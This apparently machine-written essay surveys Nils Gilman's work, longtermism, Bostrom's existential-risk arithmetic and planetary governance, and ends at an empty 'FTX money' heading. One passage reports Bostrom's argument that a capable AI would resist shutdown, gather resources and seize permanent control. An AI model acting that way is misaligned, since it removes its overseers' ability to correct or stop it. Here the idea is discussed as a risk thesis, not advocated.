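# Nils Gilman on longtermism, effective altruism and existential-risk framings of AI

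## Gilman's early work and the rise of longtermism, to 2022

Nils Gilman is a historian of ideas and a futurist who has spent most of his career outside academic posts. He has worked in software companies, consulting and university administration and, since 2017, at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. He writes about how experts imagine the future and how governments act on those ideas. In the 2020s that interest led him to write about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and about the fear that artificial intelligence could destroy that future. He came to longtermism from the history of Cold War social science. The view itself grew out of Oxford philosophy and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

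### The mandarins

Gilman's first book, *Mandarins of the Future* (2003), grew out of his doctorate at Berkeley. It is about modernization theory, the belief of many American social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s that every society travels one road from "traditional" to "modern" and that the United States had got furthest along it. Gilman follows the idea through Harvard's Department of Social Relations, a national committee of political scientists, and MIT's Center for International Studies. The economist Walt Rostow then took it to Washington. Rostow's *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, sorted all of history into five stages, ending in an age of high mass consumption. A few years later Rostow was Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. Joe McCue, a retired Air Force colonel who reviewed *Mandarins of the Future* for Strategic Studies Quarterly,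 valued it as a case study of how an academic theory became the foundation of national security strategy in the lead-up to the Vietnam War.

The theory suited officials because it implied that history was on their side, and it suited professors because it gave them a part in moving history along. De Ridder, in *Two-minute review Mandarins of the Future*, highlights Gilman's description of the postcolonial world as a place where "domestically frustrated liberals could act out their social reformist fantasies". American policymakers came to prefer "developmental dictatorships" to fragile democracies, and the supposed goal of history was used to excuse a good deal of violence. Gilman also wrote that, to a peasant, Communists and liberal capitalists seemed to want much the same thing, a central state that would collect taxes and keep its citizens docile.

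In the passages that De Ridder quotes, Gilman describes the modernizers as sincere. They were sure that their country should be the world's model, but unsure what their country was. Critics had discredited modernization theory in the universities by the 1970s, yet it went on shaping policy for decades. *Modernization Theory Never Dies* (Gilman, 2018) attributes this survival to the theory's optimistic story and the flattering role it gives policy and intellectual elites.

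Showing that a theory flatters its believers explains why it is popular but doesn't settle whether it is true. A surgeon who profits from an operation may still be right that the patient needs it. Gilman does treat modernization theory as intellectually flawed, but that claim needs a separate argument.

His view of the mandarins also softened. He told Thomas Roueché, in the magazine interview *Nils Gilman*, that he began the project in his early twenties with an acerbic view of mid-century liberals but finished it with much more sympathy for them, because he had learned what opposition they faced. Years inside large organisations then taught him how institutional change does and doesn't happen.

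### From software to the official future

Gilman first worked for about six and a half years at software companies, including Salesforce.com and BEA Systems according to his contributor note in Small Wars Journal, and then for about seven as a consultant to American intelligence agencies. He was a scenario planner at Global Business Network and the Monitor Group. Scenario planners write several different but coherent futures, rather than forecasting the most likely one, and ask a client how its plans would fare in each. From 2013 to 2017 he was chief of staff to Berkeley's chancellor. He told Roueché that the great frustration of the job was that people held his office responsible for things it had no authority over.

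The Berggruen Institute hired Gilman in the spring of 2017. The investor Nicolas Berggruen had founded it to bring people with good ideas about governance together with those who govern. After Brexit and Donald Trump's election, the institute concluded that the system of governance itself was badly broken, and it wanted a research programme to produce its own ideas. Gilman built that programme and rose to chief operating officer. According to the World Health Summit's *Dr. Nils Gilman* page, he is now a senior adviser at the institute, deputy editor of its magazine Noema and research director of the Futurific Institute in Basel, and his book *Three Visions, One Planet* is forthcoming.

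He studied these employers while he worked for them. In an email interview with Morey (2020), in *Nonprofits and Historical Research*, Gilman said that "I always try to make sense of my own jobs historically". He asked what kind of intellectual labour goes on in the tech industry and where it came from, and what it means that the American security services do their long-range planning with private firms. He told Morey that the best way to anticipate the future is to look to the past, both for its direct effects and for analogies. He added that nobody can be certain which of today's ideas will seem important in 50 or 100 years.

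Gilman took the central term of his essay "The Official Future Is Dead! Long Live the Official Future!", published in *The American Interest* in October 2017, from scenario planning. An official future is the one that an organisation or society takes for granted. As Gilman later noted in *The Schwartz Window, Revisited*, the phrase goes back to *Seven Tomorrows*, a 1982 book by Paul Hawken, James Ogilvy and Peter Schwartz. A company has an official future about its markets and growth, and a country has one about its neighbours, constitution and economy. Much of an official future is wishful thinking, and leaders who never question it will miss what is coming. Gilman nonetheless calls it a "necessary form of delusion", because people who expect the same future can live in peace and act together.

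The American version after the Cold War held that the country would stay a capitalist two-party democracy at the centre of the world order. Gilman argues that Trump's election broke that expectation. To describe what followed, he proposed a "Schwartz Window", the range of futures that supposedly sober people think could really happen. He based the idea on the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people will discuss at a given time. The Schwartz Window had last been so wide in the 1970s, when Americans could imagine anything from global capitalism to global collectivism. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan began to narrow it, and Gilman reads Francis Fukuyama's 1989 essay on the end of history as an accurate report that it had closed.

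The end of Gilman's essay in The American Interest matters most for his later work. He argues that people find an open future exhausting, so they reward whoever offers a confident new vision of it. If the old elite can't supply one, another elite will. He ends by saying that in revolutionary situations "it's usually the Leninists who win". Early in 2025 he returned to the argument and judged that events had moved towards Trumpism, though he still could not say what settled order would follow.

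This work raises the question of who gains if people believe a futurist's picture of the future. Gilman comes closest to asking it outright in his 2018 article on modernization theory. He touches on it only in passing in the 2017 essay, when he says that an official future includes assumptions about how the economy will run "and to whose benefit". In that essay he cares more about how a shared future holds a society together than about which class it favours. The question also applies to Gilman. He told Roueché that the Berggruen Institute has an "unquestionably elite theory of change", though he thinks deep change also needs a movement from below. His own later proposals, in *Children of a Modest Star*, written with Jonathan S. Blake, include a role for planners and policy thinkers.

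### Effective altruism and longtermism

The term "longtermism" was barely in use when the 2017 essay appeared. Longtermism's proponents had started from a problem about charity. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a donor's duty to help a child does not depend on how far away the child is. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" followed in 2011. MacAskill's 2019 paper "The Definition of Effective Altruism" defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the answer. He deliberately left out any claim about how much people must give.

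Effective altruism at first focused mostly on global health. Bed nets against malaria are cheap, and researchers had tested them in randomised trials. But if distance in space makes no moral difference, distance in time may not either. MacAskill built *What We Owe the Future* (2022) on that idea. He argues that future people matter morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. He concludes that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. By the time the book came out, the movement had billionaire donors.

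Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend a much more demanding version in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones that do best for the far future, and that most of the benefit of those options lies there. Someone who accepts only that the long run is a key priority can still give most of their money to bed nets, while a strong longtermist needs a special reason to do so.

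Most longtermist work has gone into preventing existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, brought the term into use in 2002. It includes a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a war that killed billions and left survivors able to rebuild. The intuition behind this comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing.

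### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom put numbers on that thought in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, then the number of possible future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that some project cuts the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A millionth is 10⁻⁶ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the cut is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million. Multiply the two:

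10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

That is 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom meant 10¹⁶ as the cautious figure. If humans settle space and minds can run on computers, his estimate rises to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

Disputing the population estimate barely affects this conclusion. Even if the future population were a thousand times smaller, the tiny reduction in risk would still be worth 100,000 lives. The conclusion depends on a few premises that are not about population size.

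One is that a life that is never lived counts as a loss, and counts in full however far in the future it would have been. Many philosophers deny this because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If only the roughly seven billion people alive in 2013 are counted, the same cut in risk saves about 70 of them in expectation, so almost all of the 100 million are possible people.

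Bostrom's calculation also assumes that humanity will survive later dangers. If it survives this one and succumbs to the next, most of the 10¹⁶ lives never happen. Suppose that the risk of extinction were one in six in every century. Survivors of the present century could then expect about five more, which at a billion people a century is five billion lives, and the cut would save about 50. David Thorstad pressed this objection in "Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils" (2022), arguing that the more dangerous one thinks every century is, the less it is worth to get through this one. Longtermists can answer that the danger is temporary, and Ord argues that humanity is passing through an unusually perilous period that it can leave behind. Bostrom's result depends heavily on that answer, which is a forecast about thousands of centuries.

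Another difficulty is the multiplication itself, which, taken at face value, favours one chance in a hundred million of saving 10¹⁶ possible lives over the certain rescue of 99 million living people. Many who accept expected value for ordinary bets balk at this. Bostrom explored the problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), in which a mugger with no weapon talks a victim out of his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money.

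Finally, the example assumes that somebody can bring about this reduction in extinction risk and know that they have. This is the premise a donor needs most and the hardest to check. Researchers can count the children who survive when bed nets are handed out, but nobody can measure a change of 10⁻⁸ in the probability of extinction, and a project meant to lower that probability might raise it.

### Why AI headed the list

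Bostrom's calculation applies to any threat, such as an asteroid or a virus. Longtermists put AI first because of a separate argument, which Bostrom set out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that machines may come to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, perhaps quickly once they can improve their own design. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable system's goals need not match human ones. Whatever its goal, the system will usually have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A powerful system with slightly wrong goals could therefore take control from humanity permanently, leaving its designers no chance to correct the mistake.

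Such a loss would be permanent and so fits the definition of existential risk. Climate change could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors able to rebuild, so it ranks much lower on this measure than it would by expected deaths this century. Effective altruists also favour neglected problems, and in 2014 very few researchers worked on AI safety. A well-designed AI might also help with all the other dangers.

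In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from all sources over the next hundred years at one in six. He put the chance from AI that doesn't share human values at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, from climate change and nuclear war at one in 1,000 each, and from all natural risks together at one in 10,000. These are Ord's judgements, since there is no record of past extinctions by AI to count from, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for climate change, so errors of that size would still leave AI ranked higher.

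## Planetary risk as Gilman's alternative, 2021 to early 2025

Ord ranks climate change far below AI. Meanwhile, Gilman and Jonathan S. Blake, a political scientist at the Berggruen Institute, were developing an account of risk in which climate change and pandemics are the central cases. Their 2021 Noema essay, *Governing In The Planetary Age*, contains most of the main ideas. Their *Children of a Modest Star* (2024) turns these ideas into a design for government, from neighbourhoods up to the whole Earth.

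### The global and the planetary

Blake and Gilman call a cross-border flow "global" if people intend it and "planetary" if they don't. Goods, money, ideas and smuggled drugs and weapons are global, while viruses, carbon dioxide and drifting plastic are planetary. They credit the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty with noticing that "globalisation" and "global warming" refer to different globes. The globe of globalisation is a human network, while that of global warming is a system of rock, air and living things that existed before people did and will outlast them.

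People can still disturb planetary processes. Gilman told Long Now (2024), a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, that there are about ten times as many humans as 300 years ago and that each consumes ten times as much on average. People warm the air by burning fossil fuels and catch new animal viruses by moving into wild land. An engineered virus does not fit the scheme neatly, because someone makes it on purpose but it then spreads like any other virus.

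The institutions with real power govern only within national borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations climate convention cover the world, but they answer to their member states. In *Governing for the planet*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Aeon, Blake and Gilman use the negotiations for a pandemic treaty as their example. Diplomats had just missed their deadline. Poorer countries feared that they would hand over samples of new pathogens and get no vaccines back, while politicians in Washington and London objected to any loss of sovereignty. Blake and Gilman wrote that the diplomats might still agree, but that a treaty among sovereign states would not be enough to govern a pandemic. WHO members adopted an agreement in May 2025, but it gives the organisation no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, and they put off the rules on sharing pathogens. A planetary agency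 would still face the dispute over who gets vaccines, though.

Gilman draws on history to argue that the world could be organized differently. As late as the 1940s, up to half the world's people lived in colonies, mandates and other arrangements that were not nation-states. The architects of the UN building planned an assembly hall for 70 members, and the UN now has 193. He told Long Now that people mistake structures a couple of generations old for permanent ones.

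Blake and Gilman want the new institutions to aim for "habitability", meaning conditions in which complex life in general, including humans, can live well. They call this aim "at once generous and selfish", since people depend on the ecosystems around them. They reject "sustainability", which they think treats nature as a stock for humans to manage carefully.

It matters which of those two words takes priority. Sabine Selchow argues that other species appear in the book only as a means of keeping humans alive. Her argument is in *Roundtable XXVI-24* by Sluga, Dalby and colleagues (2025), a set of reviews of the book for H-Diplo, a network of scholars of international history. Blake and Gilman's published reply does not address it. Their Aeon essay relies on the claim that what is bad for other species is ultimately bad for people, which is often but not always true. Wiping out a mosquito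 species that carries malaria, for example, might be very good for people. Whether to do so is a hard choice if other species matter in themselves, but mostly a question for ecologists if they matter only because they keep humans alive.

### Planetary subsidiarity, with carbon as the example

Subsidiarity is an old principle from Calvinist and Catholic thought. It holds that a larger body should not take over a task that a smaller one can do. Blake and Gilman's "planetary subsidiarity" would give authority over each issue to the smallest institution that can govern it effectively, meaning in a way that promotes habitability and the flourishing of many species. Under the present system, the nation-state has authority over every issue by default and delegates powers as it chooses. Their rule would move some of those powers down to cities and regions and others up to planetary bodies.

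For carbon emissions, for example, the first decision is how much people may emit. No city or country can settle that alone, because a tonne released in Los Angeles has the same effect on the atmosphere as a tonne released in rural Laos. The smallest jurisdiction that can set an effective limit is therefore the whole planet. A planetary institution would only set a figure such as the maximum carbon budget for each year.

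A limit burdens some people more than others, and a coal region would lose more jobs than a banking city. Blake and Gilman would have nation-states decide who pays and who gets compensation, because they think no other institution has ever managed serious redistribution. Local governments would then control "the how, not the how much", so one town might build wind turbines and another rebuild its bus network. They could also cut more than their share.

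The same rule gives a different answer for coping with the warming that happens anyway. Los Angeles has to deal with heat, fire and drought, and Miami with storms and a rising sea. Gilman argues that Los Angeles has more to learn from Perth or Cape Town than from Miami, and Miami more from Manila or Dhaka. Networks of cities could share what works without going through national governments, as nearly 100 mayors already do in a group called C40.

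The carbon example leaves out how a global emissions limit would be divided among countries. If the planetary institution allowed 30 billion tonnes in a given year, someone would have to set separate limits for India and Germany, and the two governments would disagree about how much Germany's past emissions should count against it. In the Aeon essay, nation-states simply "receive" their mandates. No nation-state can settle the division among nations, so the planetary institution would have to do it, and that decision is far more political than working out what the atmosphere can bear.

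Blake and Gilman propose separate bodies with narrow powers, such as a Planetary Atmospheric Steward and a Planetary Pandemic Agency, rather than a world government. The pandemic agency could monitor outbreaks and enforce preventive measures anywhere, which the WHO cannot do. In 2021 they also called for a planetary institution for the risks of new technology, and said AI might pass beyond human control.

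### Planetary time

Gilman calls his own way of thinking about the long term "planetary temporality", which he defines in the abstract for *Thinking in Planetary Time* (Gilman, 2025), a Long Now talk dated 28 January 2025. Western thought has kept human history apart from natural history, but he holds that the two are now inseparable. Climate and biodiversity change over geological and evolutionary spans that no one can live through. He asks how people can bring those spans into their experience and make wiser choices that help all life flourish "for millennia to come".

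In the Long Now interview about the book, a few months earlier, Blake pointed out that politics runs on elections every two or four years and that even far-sighted people seldom look past their grandchildren. He asked what it would mean to govern on the scale of a bristlecone pine. Gilman talked about evidence such as the rings of very old trees, which record thousands of years of fire and climate, and butterflies in the Rockies that are already moving their ranges uphill. He also described researchers in the Sierra Nevada who use sensors to detect chemical signs of stress from plants and insects, and mentioned bacteria, some of which reproduce in ten minutes and respond to change faster than any government ministry.

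Planetary temporality covers the near term as well as the far future. Under it, governments should attend to processes that move at many speeds, some much faster than government itself. It is less clear what they should do when these processes conflict. A forest that needs 300 years to recover and a town that needs timber this winter both have a claim, and neither the abstract nor the interview explains how to weigh them. Strong longtermists have a rule for such conflicts, whatever its faults, which is to count lives equally no matter when people live.

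### Beside the longtermist view

Gilman contrasts the planetary with the global, and habitability with sustainability. In the 2021 and 2024 essays, the Long Now interview and the reply to the H-Diplo reviewers, he does not contrast planetary risk with existential risk, and longtermism never comes up. The contrasts below are inferences from what each side says about its own view.

Longtermists want to protect humanity's potential, much of whose value lies in people who may never exist, while Blake and Gilman want to protect a living system that exists now. A galaxy full of happy digital minds, with no forests left on Earth, would be a triumph by the measure behind Bostrom's largest estimate and a failure by Blake and Gilman's. They therefore give climate change a higher priority than longtermists do. Some effective altruists have also wanted to give it higher priority. Bulletin of the Atomic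 Scientists (2022) mentions a writer on the movement's forum who complained that effective altruists ask whether climate change is existential and pay too little attention to harms that everyone agrees are huge.

The two sides also have different instincts about growth. MacAskill compares civilisation to a climber on a cliff face who will tire and fall if he stops, and Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes him as saying that stagnation may be among the biggest sources of extinction risk. Blake and Gilman start from "hardwired biophysical limits" that are dangerous to cross. The difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because MacAskill wants rapid decarbonisation and Gilman told Long Now that few major problems will be solved without new technology.

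Gilman and the longtermists both look very far ahead, though MacAskill's subtitle, "A million-year view", covers a longer span than the millennia in Gilman's abstract. They differ more in how they use that time. Bostrom multiplies by the length of the future, while Gilman uses deep time to explain how the Earth works and why governments with four-year terms manage it badly. Gilman's argument would be no stronger if the future turned out to be longer, so most of the objections to Bostrom's calculation don't apply to it. He may still face a complaint that others bring against longtermists. Kemper (2024), in *Deep time and microtime*, argues that Silicon Valley funds longtermism because its distant timescales push present injustices aside, and discusses the 10,000-year clock of Long Now, the same foundation that hosted Gilman. Talk of geological epochs could also push those injustices aside,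 though Blake and Gilman's insistence that planetary problems hurt particular people in particular places is some protection against this.

Gilman and the longtermists differ most over likelihood. A longtermist estimates a probability, however roughly, and multiplies it by the stakes. Gilman seldom gives probabilities. His model is the scientist who acts on a provisional finding and revises it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials told people to wash their hands, and later to wear masks. Gilman thinks the first advice was not wrong, given what anyone knew, and only needed revising. He wants governments to act on what they know and avoid "crazy risks". This is sensible, and it spares him from making one-in-a-hundred-million bets, but it gives a treasury very little help in deciding how to divide its money. Planetary subsidiarity offers a way to decide who should handle pandemics and who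 should handle carbon, but no way to decide which should get the next billion dollars.

The views overlap most on pandemics. "The pandemic with a case fatality rate of 10 is coming," Gilman told Roueché, perhaps in 100 years and perhaps much sooner, especially if someone engineers it. He presumably meant 10%, about ten times the rate among reported COVID-19 cases. If such a disease infected everyone alive, it would kill some 800 million people and leave more than seven billion to rebuild, so it would not normally be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. MacAskill has a worse pandemic in mind. According to a 2022 review of his book *What We Owe the Future* by the blogger Bayesian Investor, he cites expert opinion that there is a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic causing extinction by 2100. Even without counting future lives, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts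 to 80 million expected deaths. Either danger is reason enough to watch for outbreaks, and a government can do that without deciding what it owes to people a million years from now. Bayesian Investor similarly complains that MacAskill's book often gives near-term reasons for a good deed and then credits longtermism.

As for who decides, longtermists have mostly addressed donors and people choosing careers, though MacAskill also wants stronger liberal institutions so that moral views can keep developing, as Plant notes in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. MacAskill worries about a generation locking in its own values, and Prospect points out that nobody can be sure today's values are the right ones. Blake and Gilman would write one value, habitability, into the purpose of every institution. Both sides fear a global tyranny. Bostrom counts a permanent one among his existential risks,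 and one of the futures Blake and Gilman want to avoid is an authoritarian planetary hegemon, which they place in Beijing.

### The reviewers and the reply

The book's proposal leaves open questions about power, though few readers have doubted that viruses cross borders. Blake and Gilman list their own unanswered questions, including how planetary institutions would get others to comply, who would fund them and who would appoint their experts. A friend of theirs kept asking "Where are the guns?" Selchow repeats these questions in the H-Diplo roundtable and says she will wait for answers before following the proposal further. In their reply, Blake and Gilman say they meant to open a conversation and that critics should suggest their own designs. They do not say what would happen to a government that ignored its carbon mandate.

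They come closest when they answer Simon Dalby, a scholar of environmental security, who pointed out that the book has almost nothing on national security, usually a state's first concern. They agree that the subject needs work and add, "You cannot deter a virus or compel a carbon compound." That is true, but a state can compel the owner of a coal plant, and under their scheme some institution would need the power to compel the state.

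Selchow's other worry is technocracy, which the book openly embraces. Experts would set limits on behaviour everywhere, relying on what Blake and Gilman call planetary sapience, the Earth's growing ability to understand itself through science and sensors. The reply again leaves open who would choose the experts. City Journal attacks the same feature from the right, as a plan to hand civilisation's biggest problems to elite institutions. At a Berggruen summit in Venice in November 2024, the scholar Holly Jean Buck remarked that a room of technocrats making decisions for them was exactly what the conservative rural communities she studies fear. When Roueché put this to Gilman, he fell back on the need for a movement from below. That suggests how planetary institutions might come about, but it doesn't explain how voters could remove the people running them. In the notes to a later interview,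 Per Capita's *In Conversation with Nils Gilman*, he presents narrow planetary bodies as a way to preserve local democratic agency. Under the carbon scheme, voters would keep their say over methods and costs but lose it over the cap.

Dalby also doubts that small is always good, since local governments can be reactionary or tyrannical and property developers can wreck a wetland that migrating birds need. Sluga and colleagues got the direct answer that planetary subsidiarity justifies moving a local institution's authority to a larger one if the local one fails to achieve habitability. This deals with the developer, but it also means that a town keeps its autonomy only while it governs well by a standard it did not choose, and somebody above it has to judge whether it does.

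Stefanie Fishel, the friendliest of the three reviewers, asked for more on Indigenous and non-Western traditions. Blake and Gilman agreed, and pointed to the Whanganui River in New Zealand, whose representatives sit on the board that manages its watershed. They responded much more sharply to Selchow's most fundamental objection, that modern institutions produced the crisis and extending them may make it worse. Selchow wants a new language for planetary life first. Blake and Gilman replied that planetary thinking "entails politics, not psychotherapy", and that critique had not reduced emissions, though their own proposal has not done so yet either.

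In the Aeon essay, they admit that they see no path from the current system of sovereign states to the one they propose. Dalby mentions two cases that suggest the current system sometimes works. States agreed by treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the WHO's member states eradicated smallpox. Sovereignty did not stop either effort, though both problems were easier to solve than carbon emissions. Only a few companies made the chemicals that destroyed ozone, and smallpox passed directly between people, with no animal carrier.

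Gilman expects disaster to provide the push for planetary cooperation. In his opening address in Venice, *The Planetary* (Gilman, 2024), he said that institutions often change only after a catastrophe or a very credible threat of one. He borrowed a scenario from Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, in which a heatwave kills tens of millions of people in India and makes such cooperation thinkable. COVID-19 is poor evidence for this because, as Gilman himself said, the world soon went back to normal. A disaster can also prompt change only if it leaves survivors to learn from it. Longtermists worry most about disasters that would leave none, so the credible threat of one would have to be enough.

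## Gilman's criticism of longtermism and Silicon Valley's thinkers, 2022 to 2026

Reviewers of *Children of a Modest Star* asked Blake and Gilman who would hold power in a planetary system of government. Gilman asks much the same question of the technology industry's favourite thinkers. In *Silicon Valley's Organic Intellectuals*, he argues that they design whole new societies but hardly ever say who would run them. The essay appeared in his newsletter, *Small Precautions*, probably in the middle of 2025, because it is missing from the newsletter's mid-April list of posts that year and passes judgement on Elon Musk's time at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Gilman doesn't mention longtermism or effective altruism in the essay, so anyone who uses it against them is extending his argument.

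### Gramsci in Silicon Valley

The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci developed his theory of intellectuals in one of Mussolini's prisons. Traditional intellectuals, such as philosophers and priests, think of themselves as independent of any class, though in practice they often help the dominant one. Organic intellectuals come from a particular class, take part in its practical work, and give it an understanding of itself and a case for leading everyone else. Gilman opens with Gramsci's remark that a rising group wins over traditional intellectuals faster if it has also produced its own organic intellectuals.

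The term helps explain why founders and investors write manifestos. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm publishes essays and podcasts about a future of abundance and owns stakes in the companies that are supposed to bring it about, whereas a sociologist who describes a new kind of society usually has no financial interest in it. Gilman sees such writing as part of how founders and investors gain money and influence.

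Gilman slightly weakens Gramsci's idea that a class creates its own intellectuals when he applies it to Silicon Valley. Gramsci defined classes economically, but Gilman defines this one by a shared ethos, technical skill and faith in technology. If shared beliefs define the class, we learn nothing new by finding that its intellectuals share them. He could have defined it economically, since founders and venture capitalists are owners in the ordinary sense, and Gramsci's first example of a class that creates its intellectuals was the capitalist entrepreneur.

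Gilman names seven men. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer turned political writer, wants the state run like a company, by a chief executive with absolute authority. The investor Balaji Srinivasan wants online communities to crowdfund land around the world and eventually win diplomatic recognition as "network states". Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, thinks monopolies drive real progress and democratic consensus obstructs it. Andreessen would let markets and new technology make the state largely irrelevant. Ben Goertzel expects artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, within three years, and wants to spread it over a network that no company or government controls. Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, are older and gentler figures who like systems that grow without a plan.

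According to Gilman, the seven share an enemy, the "high modernist" state. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes governments of this kind, which tried to redesign society from above, with collective farms and planned cities such as Brasília, and ignored what local people knew. Most of the seven prefer networks to hierarchies and want people to be free to leave one system and join another, "assuming one can pay", as Gilman puts it.

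### Who decides?

Gilman mainly criticizes these thinkers for avoiding the problem of political power. They seldom explain how a network would settle a conflict or protect a minority, or who could be held responsible when things went wrong. He makes an exception for Yarvin, who does offer an answer, though a chilling one. The rest seem to assume that software will make political struggle unnecessary. Gilman adds that several of these men got annoyed when he raised the subject.

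The charge is a good one, as Srinivasan's network state shows. If a majority in a network state of 10,000 members voted to double the fees, Srinivasan's remedy for the outvoted minority would be exit. He takes the term from the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted it with voice, meaning complaint and protest from inside. Exit works well for a member who rents a flat and keeps savings in dollars. But a member who has bought a house on the community's land and holds its currency would lose a great deal by leaving, especially if others were leaving too. That member needs a vote, a court or some other form of voice, and somebody has to enforce the court's decision.

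Gilman offers much less evidence of what happens in practice. He points to how Musk ran Twitter and DOGE, where Musk got rid of moderators, rules and experts. Gilman sees an "implicit theory" behind this that AI-powered software would fill the gap, and he says the result at Twitter was more misinformation, harassment and distrust. But Musk is not one of the seven, Gilman inferred the theory from Musk's conduct, and firing a website's moderators doesn't test network states or decentralised AI.

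Several of the newsletter's readers objected to the list. One wrote that Brand and Yarvin had little in common beyond some connection to San Francisco's countercultures and tech scene. Another thought the new "tech right" was deliberately rejecting Brand's generation, much as the ex-communist Whittaker Chambers rejected communism. Someone who appears to be Gilman replied in defence of "lumping before splitting". He argued that nobody would mind if he grouped defence intellectuals or international lawyers this way, and that these men do share a hostility to the high modernist state. Lumping is a reasonable way to start, but that hostility is a very weak bond, since Scott, a Yale professor with anarchist sympathies, felt it too.

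A third reader argued from the other side that the talk of decentralisation was false. In this reader's view, the Valley's thinkers would move central power from the East Coast to the West Coast and give it to a different small group. Gilman partly agrees, noting that their designs still have a potential for control. But his own proposals have a similar gap. He and Blake listed how to appoint experts and enforce decisions among their unanswered questions, which is candid but leaves a planetary agency about as undefined as a network state.

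### Longtermism by name

Gilman has made no known direct statement about longtermism, effective altruism, Sam Bankman-Fried or AI "doomers" (people who expect AI to destroy humanity). He may well have made one on social media or in a less-noticed newsletter post. The titles in *Small Precautions* from February to April 2025 are mostly about Trump and his movement. The topics of his interview with the podcast From the New World, which is from 2022 or later and runs more than three hours, range from the Supreme Court to the "problems of power analysis" but don't include longtermism or effective altruism. He doesn't bring up either movement with Roueché.

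In 2026 Gilman returned to the industry's picture of the future as a guest on the Berggruen Institute's podcast *Futurology*, in an episode titled "What Exactly is Futurology?", released soon after mid-May. The episode's summary, in the show's words rather than Gilman's, describes technologists turning science fiction plots into "systems of command and control that only they govern". It also credits Gilman with describing a "future-industrial complex" that emerged in the twentieth century. Works mentioned in the episode include *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, and Gilman's essays on the official future and on the Valley's intellectuals.

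"Only they govern" is too strong if taken literally, since courts and regulators have some power over every technology company. In its summary of a 6 May episode with Gilman and the scholar Nick Srnicek, the Berggruen Institute gave a more careful version of the complaint, that AI has concentrated power in companies that own the infrastructure and move faster than states can regulate them. Readers can check that claim by looking at who owns the data centres and how long a law takes to pass. The complaint about science fiction is weaker, because Gilman also borrows from a novel, Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, when he imagines how planetary cooperation might begin.

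Gilman's charge about power partly fits longtermists. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt start to fill a gap that he would recognise. They accept that most discussions of longtermism focus on individuals, for example on where philanthropists should donate. They argue that institutions also shape the long-run future, so improving that future may be a key political priority, or even the key one.

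Other longtermist work openly considers extreme state power. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if technology let almost any small group devastate civilisation, and explored whether survival might then require near-total surveillance. That would take a more ambitious state than any in Scott's book, and most of Gilman's seven would hate it. The philosopher Émile Torres has attacked longtermism for leading to such surveillance. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* counters that a longtermist can reject Bostrom's picture of the threat. It argues that nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change have come largely from state militaries and big companies, and that the next dangers probably will too, so watching everybody would add little safety. The reply leaves open who could restrain those militaries and companies, which is the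 question Gilman raises.

His list would also be odd for an attack on longtermists. Goertzel wants to hasten the technology that many of them fear. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) lists "existential risk" among the ideas he blames for demoralising society. One of Gilman's readers recalled that Andreessen dismissed worries about AI safety, then blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing a detailed rebuttal. Brand seems closer to longtermism because he co-founded the Long Now Foundation. But even Torres, in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), warns readers not to confuse long-term thinking with longtermism, which goes far beyond the complaint that society is short-sighted.

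Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru later also grouped seven beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym "TESCREAL". Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. A reader can't infer from it what a person wants done about AI, because it covers both people who want to build a superhuman machine as fast as possible and people who want governments to forbid it.

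*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* gives an example of a critic misdescribing a single author rather than a movement. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that the first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, but leaves out the start of the sentence, "for standard utilitarians". Bostrom was describing what follows from standard utilitarianism, which he does not himself hold.

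### The FTX money

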